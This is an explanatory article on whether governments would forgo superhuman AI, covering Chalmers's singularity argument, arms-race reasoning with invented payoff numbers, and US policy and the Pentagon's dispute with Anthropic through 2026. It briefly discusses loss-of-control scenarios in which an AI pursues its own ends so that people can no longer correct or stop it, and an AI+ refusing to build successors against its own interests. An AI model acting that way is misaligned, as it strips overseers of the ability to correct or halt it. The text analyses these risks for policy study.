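# National security demand for advanced AI and whether states would forgo it

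## Human refusal as an obstacle to superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence more capable than the best humans across most cognitive work. As of December 2026, it does not exist. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that people will eventually build it, and that the first such systems will help design much better ones. Most objections to this argument are about what machines can do, but another is that people might choose not to build superhuman AI even if they could, or that some people might stop others from building it.

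Those who doubt that people could refuse to build superhuman AI usually argue that governments will not accept such a refusal, because whoever stops leaves the advantage to a rival. This argument depends on claims about what states want and fear and how they have treated dangerous technologies before. Evidence can support or undermine these claims, though people often treat the argument as obvious.

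### Chalmers's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good's name for the result was an "intelligence explosion"; the popular name is the singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into a numbered argument, so that a sceptic would have to say which step fails:

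1. Absent defeaters, humans will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which no program in 2010 was. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers deliberately kept the time frames loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

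Later writers mostly use other terms. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, a slightly higher bar than Chalmers's "AI". Superintelligence is his AI++. Superhuman AI covers both AI+ and AI++. It is the useful term for asking whether a government would refuse to build such AI, because a government would face that question well before anyone reached AI++.

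For the first step, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second step, he argued that AI's makers will probably be able to improve the method that produces it, as they improve nearly every program they write.

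The third step also depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point and no explosion happens. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible but not proven, and he named it as perhaps the best point for an opponent to challenge.

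### Defeaters

The phrase "absent defeaters" appears in every line of the argument. Chalmers defined a defeater as something that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Limits on how intelligent anything can be, or diminishing returns of the sort just described, are not defeaters in this sense, because they mean that the capacity was never there. A broader definition that included anything that prevents superintelligence would reduce the conclusion to the nearly empty claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

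He then reasoned that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, wants to do it enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So a failure must come from the circumstances or from the wanting. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war that halts technological progress, or a shortage of energy or money. (Chalmers admitted that resource limits blur the line, since someone without the resources arguably lacks the capacity too.) Motivational defeaters lie in what people or machines want, and he named two forms:

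- **Disinclination.** Those able to build superhuman AI do not want to. Chalmers thought it possible that most humans would come to feel this way as the event drew closer.
- **Active prevention.** Someone stops others from building it. The means he mentioned were legal, financial and military, and he doubted that they would work indefinitely.

An AI+ might also refuse to create its successor, because its designers made it that way or because it judged the successor to be against its interests, and it might stop other systems from creating one. Chalmers granted that a single AI+ eager to build better AI would be enough to overcome all this resistance if it came first. Otherwise, he wrote, other AI+ systems might hold it in check.

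Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely of these obstacles. But he thought it far from obvious that any defeater would arise, so he took the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously. He attached no probability to either view. The first view only ranks the obstacles against one another, so it is compatible with thinking that refusal is unlikely.

### The West Point discussion

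The question of whether states would forgo advanced AI comes from footnote 14 of Chalmers's article, which is attached to his sentence about active prevention. Chalmers had discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. Someone raised the possibility that the US military or another branch of the government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race once governments grasped what was at stake. On this reasoning, he wrote, AI+ would carry risks for the US government, but Chinese AI+, for example, would carry far greater ones.

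This is slight evidence. Chalmers did not say when the conversation took place or how many people were present, and cadets do not make national policy. He also reported the reasoning without quite endorsing it. But the footnote does show how people training for military command saw the matter at a time when superhuman AI was a topic for philosophers. They accepted for the sake of discussion that the technology was dangerous, and concluded that the danger was a reason to develop it first.

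Another American officer, Kyle Robert Hopkins, asked in *Singularity Race*, his thesis for the US Army Command and General Staff College, how an adversary could use artificial superintelligence to gain an asymmetric advantage over the United States. He concluded that it posed an extreme risk to future operations. By starting with an adversary that already has the technology, he took for granted that somebody would build it.

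Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who popularized the term "singularity", made a stronger version of this argument before the West Point conversation. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Vinge allowed that superhuman machines might prove impossible, for instance if computer hardware stopped improving. But if they were possible, he wrote, they would come, even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it. He argued that advances in automation bring such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

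The cadets' consensus was about one government looking at its rivals, but Vinge made a much broader claim about all governments at once. If every government sincerely forbids the machine, it is not clear who the "someone else" is. It would have to be a state that cheats or a private group that hides from its own police. Either is possible, but Vinge did not argue for either in the essay, and he cited no case of a ban that failed in this way. He based the claim on what he called humans' natural competitiveness.

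Chalmers came to doubt that active prevention would work, a separate concern from the doubt at West Point about whether a government would try it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a superhuman system that would detect and block attempts to build other superhuman systems until people understood the risks better. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so by the time it was ready, an ordinary system one level higher would probably exist. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but he was not convinced that countries could coordinate on that scale, and one breakaway project could ruin the effort.

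### Why states matter twice

A company unwilling to build superhuman AI cannot stop its competitors from building it. Investors and banks control some of the financial means on Chalmers's list, but it is states that pass and enforce laws or send soldiers. So disinclination among researchers or the public leads to active prevention only if a government acts on it.

The public has some unease about AI that a government could act on. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Neither answer means that respondents want to forgo superhuman AI, and worry about electricity bills explains part of the opposition to data centres. Some politicians do want to forgo it. Senator Bernie Sanders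 and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Only a state could impose such a ban, but the proposal is not evidence that the United States is about to do so.

Governments also buy AI, and in some projects they build it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes a project, under the Secretary of Energy, to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI system for research. In the White House's 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Donald Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger and raises new national security considerations,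 and he credited American leadership in part to a refusal to regulate the industry too heavily. The government that could forbid superhuman AI thus expects to gain from the research that leads towards it, whereas a public health ministry usually has a smaller stake in a product it might ban.

### The rivalry, and a warning about words

China, the foreign power in Chalmers's footnote, was still the United States' rival in AI in 2026. After a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A White House memo earlier in the year had accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI from American companies on an industrial scale (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Xi, speaking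 at the White House, called for AI development to remain always under human control, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Superintelligence was still hypothetical in early December, but people who run AI laboratories spoke of it as close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was coming soon and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems that improve themselves without constraint (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Anthropic, another leading developer, listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its share offering prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware.

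In American government documents, "Super Intelligence" may now simply mean AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the full text in the Hindustan Times, the order defines SI as whatever US law already counted as artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set. The definition doesn't require a system to surpass humans, so a program that recommends films would qualify. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, so the official meaning may change.

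A federal statement from October 2026 about leading the world in super intelligence is therefore about AI in general, and is not evidence that the United States has decided to build superintelligence. The same goes for the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, because the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The older sense is still in use, though. When Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence, he did not mean all AI, since he also asked for only a pause on advanced forms of AI. Federal usage is not consistent either. Giella found both terms on a single State Department web page, and documents from before the order keep their old wording because it does not require agencies to revise them. California's governor has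 ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

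## The argument that no state will forgo it

A state forgoes superhuman AI when it could build it, or let others build it on its territory, but does neither. Governments can also hold back in milder ways, and people who disagree about whether states would hold back are often thinking of different kinds of restraint.

### Degrees of holding back

The mildest step a state could take towards forgoing AI is to stop funding it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. The example comes from *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, an essay on technologies that states delayed or never built. AI research continued elsewhere. In 2026 private companies build the leading systems, so a government that only stopped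 funding AI would not be forgoing it.

A government can also try to slow the work. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The framework was meant to let work on safety overtake work on capability. Laboratories that kept to it could still reach superhuman AI, but they would do so later.

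A cap allows AI development up to a set level. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith discusses the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal for such a cap, which would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote for himself, suspects that this would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes. A cap at human level would be what Chalmers calls a defeater, an obstacle on the path from AI to AI+ (AI beyond human level).

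A halt stops work on advanced AI for a period or until some condition holds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). If those conditions were never met, the halt would be permanent.

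The last degree is to renounce the technology indefinitely. The computer scientist Bill Joy called this "relinquishment" in a 2000 essay and saw no other realistic protection against the most dangerous technologies.

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", so no act of restraint could refute it. Restraint could disprove the unconditional forecast that superintelligence is coming, but his loose time frames put that forecast's deadline centuries away. In his reply to critics, Chalmers said he was counting on this time scale to make his premises more plausible. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2040, a ten-year halt would move it to 2050 and a fifty-year halt to 2090, and the forecast would be right in both cases.

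States could prove the forecast wrong only by renouncing superhuman AI, or capping AI below that level, for centuries. Every state able to build it would have to comply, willingly or under compulsion, because a single holdout could build superintelligence and make the forecast true. Defending the forecast therefore requires only that one capable state refuse to hold back, which is a much weaker claim than that no state will forgo superhuman AI.

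Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last even several decades. Many actors might become able to develop AI unsafely, a change of political leadership could take a country out of the agreement, and inspectors would struggle to verify limits on research into algorithms.

Shorter halts may still be worthwhile. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who worry about AI tend to mistakenly treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he estimated that another year of waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thought this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

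Roussel and colleagues conclude from a formal model that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. But when both states in the model pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, without any risk of catastrophe. The moratorium is a slower, safer route to superintelligence, so the result does not show that a state would gain by renouncing the technology.

### The premises

The West Point discussion and Vinge's essay contain most of the argument that states will not hold back, but neither sets it out in steps. A full version needs five premises:

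1. Governments want superhuman AI for their security.
2. If one state forgoes superhuman AI, a rival will probably build it (the replacement premise).
3. For that state, the rival's superhuman AI is worse than its own, even counting the risks of its own (the comparison premise).
4. No state can be sure that its rivals are also holding back.
5. Governments act on these reasons.

The conclusion is that no state able to build superhuman AI will forgo it.

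Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the argument differently. He finds four theses behind the case for an American race: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals; that it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first; that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying to get it is the best bet even after rivals react. These theses concern what the United States should do. A prediction about what governments will do must also assume that they act on such reasons, but it doesn't require that winning be good for anyone. A government that expects its own superhuman AI to be a disaster may still prefer it to a rival's if it expects the rival's to be worse.

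The desire for security gives a government reason to build advanced AI and to expect its rivals to do the same. Evidence that a government wants to lead in technology isn't enough to establish that desire. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the dominant aim in American politics when they wrote. A state can pursue the lead without joining the race. They also argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under demanding conditions. It would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate and improve military capability very rapidly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The first premise can be true even if these conditions aren't met, provided that governments believe the military value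 is high. The United States government's statements and actions are one test of whether governments believe this.

The replacement premise makes restraint a strategic disadvantage. Without it, a state that stopped could expect that no one would build superhuman AI, and it would lose only the technology's benefits. Roussel and colleagues cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is only indirect evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States stopped.

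The comparison premise covers only which of two states builds superhuman AI, not whether either outcome is better than having no superhuman AI. Whether a rival's system would be worse depends on how likely each side is to lose control of what it builds, and on what each would do with a system it could control.

### What the West Point argument leaves out

The West Point consensus was that prevention would make a foreign power more likely to be first. This is almost true by definition, because a state that stops cannot be first. But the chance of a foreign power being first could still be low, and whether stopping is the worse choice depends on how high that chance is.

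Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a world with no superhuman AI be worth 0 to a state. Loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own ends and people can no longer correct or stop it, is worth −100. A safe win for the state is worth +20 and a safe win for its rival −20. Loss of control has a 30% chance whoever builds. The two systems are then worth, on average:

- the state's own: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 20 = −16
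- the rival's: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × (−20) = −44

Suppose that if the state builds, its rival will too, one of them will succeed, and the state has a 70% chance of being first. The state's expected payoff from building is then 0.7 × (−16) + 0.3 × (−44) = −24.4. If it stops, its expected payoff is −44*q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival goes on to succeed. Building is therefore better only if *q* is above 24.4/44, or about 0.55.

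The comparison premise is true here, since the rival's AI is nearly three times as bad as the state's own. Stopping can still be better, even if the West Point claim is also true. If stopping raises the rival's chance of success from 30% to 50%, the state expects −22 from stopping and −24.4 from building. Even the replacement premise doesn't quite make building the better choice if "probably" means only "more likely than not", because stopping is still slightly better at 52%.

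The threshold depends heavily on the risk of losing control and on the state's chance of being first. The table holds the other values fixed and gives the probability of the rival's success above which building is better. "Any" means that building is better at every probability.

| Risk of losing control | 50% chance of being first | 70% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | any | any |
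| 15% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The 15% row uses the risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing, which they drew from surveys of AI researchers. In data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. These answers don't point to 15% specifically, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys leave a lot of uncertainty.

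A government that sees little risk and has a large lead would build no matter what its rival did, so the rival is not really its reason for building. With these values, being the only one to build is worth more than nobody building whenever the risk is below about 17%. Above that, fear of a rival can lead a government to build when it otherwise wouldn't, but the more dangerous the technology looks, the surer the government has to be that its rival would succeed.

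The illustration also assumes that racing does not affect the risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that it does, because competition pushes states to build advanced AI before they can adequately control it. If the risk is 40% when two states race but 30% when a rival builds alone, the threshold in the main example rises from 0.55 to 0.8.

Finally, a state that is ahead can also slow down and use the time for safety work without falling behind, an option Carlsmith describes as "burning a lead". The argument from rivalry has little force against this form of restraint, because the rival never overtakes the leader. But the state can slow down only for as long as its lead allows, which may not be long if everyone else is racing.

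### Doubt about the rival

In the main example, building is worth −16 to a state even if its rival has stopped, while it would get 0 if neither built. Each state therefore prefers that neither builds, and would have no reason to start again if it knew the other had stopped. So the first three premises may show that a state should not stop alone, but they don't rule out both states stopping together. The argument depends heavily on the claim that no state can be sure of its rivals, because that claim has to rule out a joint stop.

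Proposals for a pause often ask both sides to stop. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the pause Anthropic proposed would require laboratories in several countries, including both the United States and China, to suspend work together, subject to effective verification. Some critics miss this. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter describes a pause in both countries, and an opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral one.

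The premise about doubt is also too weak. No state can be sure what its rival's laboratories are doing, but it may not need to be. Suppose that the rival has already decided in secret whether to build, and that a rival building alone is certain to succeed. With the values in the main example, a state that is 60% confident of the rival's restraint expects −17.6 from stopping and about −19.4 from building. Stopping is better until the chance that the rival is building passes about 45%. This threshold is lower than the earlier one because a state that builds against a rival that has stopped is certain to be first. The premise should therefore be that no state can be confident enough of its rival's restraint to stop, given the risks it sees.

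How much confidence a government needs in its rival's restraint depends on how large it thinks the risk of losing control of the technology is. A government that thinks the risk is small would rather build alone than see nobody build, so no assurance will persuade it to hold back. One that thinks the risk is large may accept a good deal of doubt about its rival. Katzke and Futerman think the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is very dangerous for every state involved. They conclude that the obstacle is a lack of trust, which verification could address.

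If a government is building advanced AI only because of rivalry, its rival is well placed to propose restraint. Grace argued in 2022 that if only the fear that China would "barge ahead" kept the United States from making laws to reduce the risk, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree. The same would be true with the countries reversed. A refusal would suggest that the government had other reasons to build or did not trust the offer.

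### From reasons to conduct

The last premise moves the argument from what would serve a state's interests to what its government will do. In a later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes whether people are racing from whether their incentives really have the structure of a race, which people often confuse. Laboratories and governments may go as fast as they can even though doing so is bad for them.

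Mistaken beliefs or domestic politics could cause this. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the risk of losing control may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not want a mutual slowdown either. Roussel and colleagues list treating each state as a single rational player among the limits of their model. They note that in the United States, the governing party is also trying to keep power, with a presidential election every four years, so short-term decisions may go against the country's long-term interests.

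Governments may also hold back when the argument predicts that they would build. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* gives examples of states that dropped promising technologies because of cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments or worries about risk. It concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational interest would suggest. However, it finds that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned projects had distant, uncertain benefits and nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution often controlled the work. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each generation of systems while they build the next.

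## What the United States government has said and done

The argument's first premise is that governments want superhuman AI for their security. American officials plainly want AI, but they may want military uses for existing AI, a lead over China, or superhuman AI itself. Only the last would make the premise true as it stands. The first two could lead to a demand for superhuman AI if equipping the armed forces or staying ahead of China came to require it. But a government might want both for years without deciding to build superhuman AI.

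### Four documents, 2024 to 2026

President Joe Biden set out the government's position in October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to help write international rules for it. He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", whom he did not name, if it moved too slowly.

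To protect the American lead in AI, Biden told departments to bring foreign AI specialists into the country faster, and gave intelligence officials 90 days to recommend better ways of spotting foreign threats to American AI companies. To get AI into use, he gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying it. The group had until day 210 to propose changes to the procurement rules. He did not specify an amount of funding for any of these measures.

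The memorandum comes closest to addressing superhuman AI in its orders on testing. Biden gave the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The institute was to check whether a model could help hackers, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or act maliciously on its own. It was also to check whether a model could automate the development of other models with such abilities, which is a small part of what I. J. Good meant by an intelligence explosion. So officials in 2024 thought the possibility worth watching, but Biden neither ordered nor prohibited building such a system.

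He also defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, so what the term covers changes as the best systems improve. In 2024, the frontier AI that agencies were ordered to use was well below human level at much of their work. The term will also cover superhuman models if companies produce them.

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's directive on AI oversight and asked for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The White House published the resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), that July under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford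 (2025) interpreted the plan as seeking supremacy in the race with China through innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

The plan also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep their global preeminence, in a passage that MeriTalk quoted. It proposes a virtual proving ground at the Pentagon for AI and autonomous systems, which DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) highlighted. But its main demand is for a lead over rivals, which a country can hold at any level of technology. If every country stopped at today's systems, the United States could still dominate. One heading on the White House website covers research into AI interpretability, control and robustness, so the planners at least regarded control as an unsolved technical problem.

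In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI platform for scientific research. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission had asked for a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The Genesis Mission is instead meant to train models for particular sciences and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

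Trump's order gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, 90 days to identify the government's available computing resources, and 240 days to review laboratories where robots could run experiments under AI direction. The secretary was to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of the challenges by day 270, 21 August 2026. The order named no sum and made the work depend on whatever money Congress provided. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) described the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

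This is a demand for AI as a scientific tool, justified by a race for "global technology dominance". It could still matter for superhuman AI, because an intelligence explosion depends on automated research, and chip design is among the listed fields. But Trump asked for yearly reports on scientific advances, publications and prototypes, whereas someone racing to build superintelligence would want to know how capable the AI systems had become.

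The Pentagon's strategy of 9 January 2026 is the most combative of the four documents. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued it as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted an "AI-first" fighting force. He ordered seven projects:

- Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with and against AI
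- Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes
- Ender's Foundry, for simulations
- Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years
- Project Grant, on deterrence
- GenAI.mil, which gives leading commercial models to the department's three million staff
- Enterprise Agents, for office work

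Each project had six months to show a first result to its users and had to report progress every month. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing power but gave no figure. He expected to draw on existing programmes, money from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were already putting into AI.

Everything on this list is a military or administrative use of AI that companies already sell or soon will. Hegseth did not order anyone to build a system beyond human ability, but he required that the latest models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. If a company released a superhuman model, the Pentagon would have 30 days to field it, and no one would have had to decide that the United States should have one.

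Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well an AI's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.) The cadets at West Point reasoned in much the same way. None of the other three documents supports the argument as directly as Hegseth's statement. However, he was writing about how fast to field commercial models, and someone can accept a model that sometimes misbehaves in order to move faster without accepting one that nobody could switch off.

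### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also gave his officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The department was already in a dispute with Anthropic over that phrase. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to deploy its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account, in which the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted on having it for all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

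On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that continued use of Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

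Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that a supplier does neither by enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence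 system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling left contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a national security threat. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November.

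The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to decide for itself how it uses AI. It is weak evidence of a race for superhuman AI, and may even be evidence against one, since the department gave up one of the most advanced American models over two limits on its use. Officials who believed that the best model would decide the contest with China had a reason to accept those limits for a while, though they may also have expected Anthropic to yield or thought that its competitors' models were good enough. The case also suggests that Hegseth tolerates imperfect alignment only up to a point, because the department told the court it feared a system that would not do what its users wanted.

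The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is another case of demand for military AI. The Pentagon could want such a command without wanting superintelligence, because an autonomous weapon can find and attack a target without being better than people at most cognitive work.

In June 2026 the White House also banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails, and they relied on export control law because, as The Straits Times noted, the country had no safety law specific to AI. Yet in the same month Trump signed an order that lets companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. The order gives officials up to 30 days with a new model, while the draft had given them up to 90, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government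 Preview of AI Models*.

The ban covered finished models and ended quickly, so it falls well short of what Chalmers meant by active prevention. But it counts against the idea that rivalry with China always comes first, because officials who saw a specific danger restrained a leading American developer during what they call a race.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several competing companies agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) also reports that he blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen, and predicted that AI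 would do far more good than harm.

He gave more reasons over the following days. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that the warnings were a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. According to Mint, he posted before the Chinese leader's visit on 24 September that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", meaning AI, "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, which is more plausible than the literal reading, which could describe a freeze.

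On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the controls, and to put an independent board committee in charge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *US AI accord* (Business Standard) notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, but notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. None of the reported promises would stop a company from building superhuman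 AI.

Trump's reasons only partly match the West Point consensus. He shared the cadets' worry about a foreign lead but denied that an intelligence explosion might be dangerous, which they accepted. In the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers, a government that puts the risk of losing control below about 17% would build superhuman AI even if no rival did. A president who is sure that machines will not take over is in that position, if he is considering superhuman AI at all. Competition with China may therefore add little to his reasons for refusing, although he mentions it first.

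His refusal is therefore strong evidence that the United States under Trump will not slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that rivalry forces governments to build what they fear, because he says he doesn't fear it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is a better example of that reasoning, because he wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away" but also warned that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security.

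### Whether officials believe in superintelligence

A rival reading of this record is that officials want AI as an industry and as a weapon but don't believe that superintelligence is coming. If so, they would neither seek it nor refuse it. The two readings imply different things about what the government would say and do.

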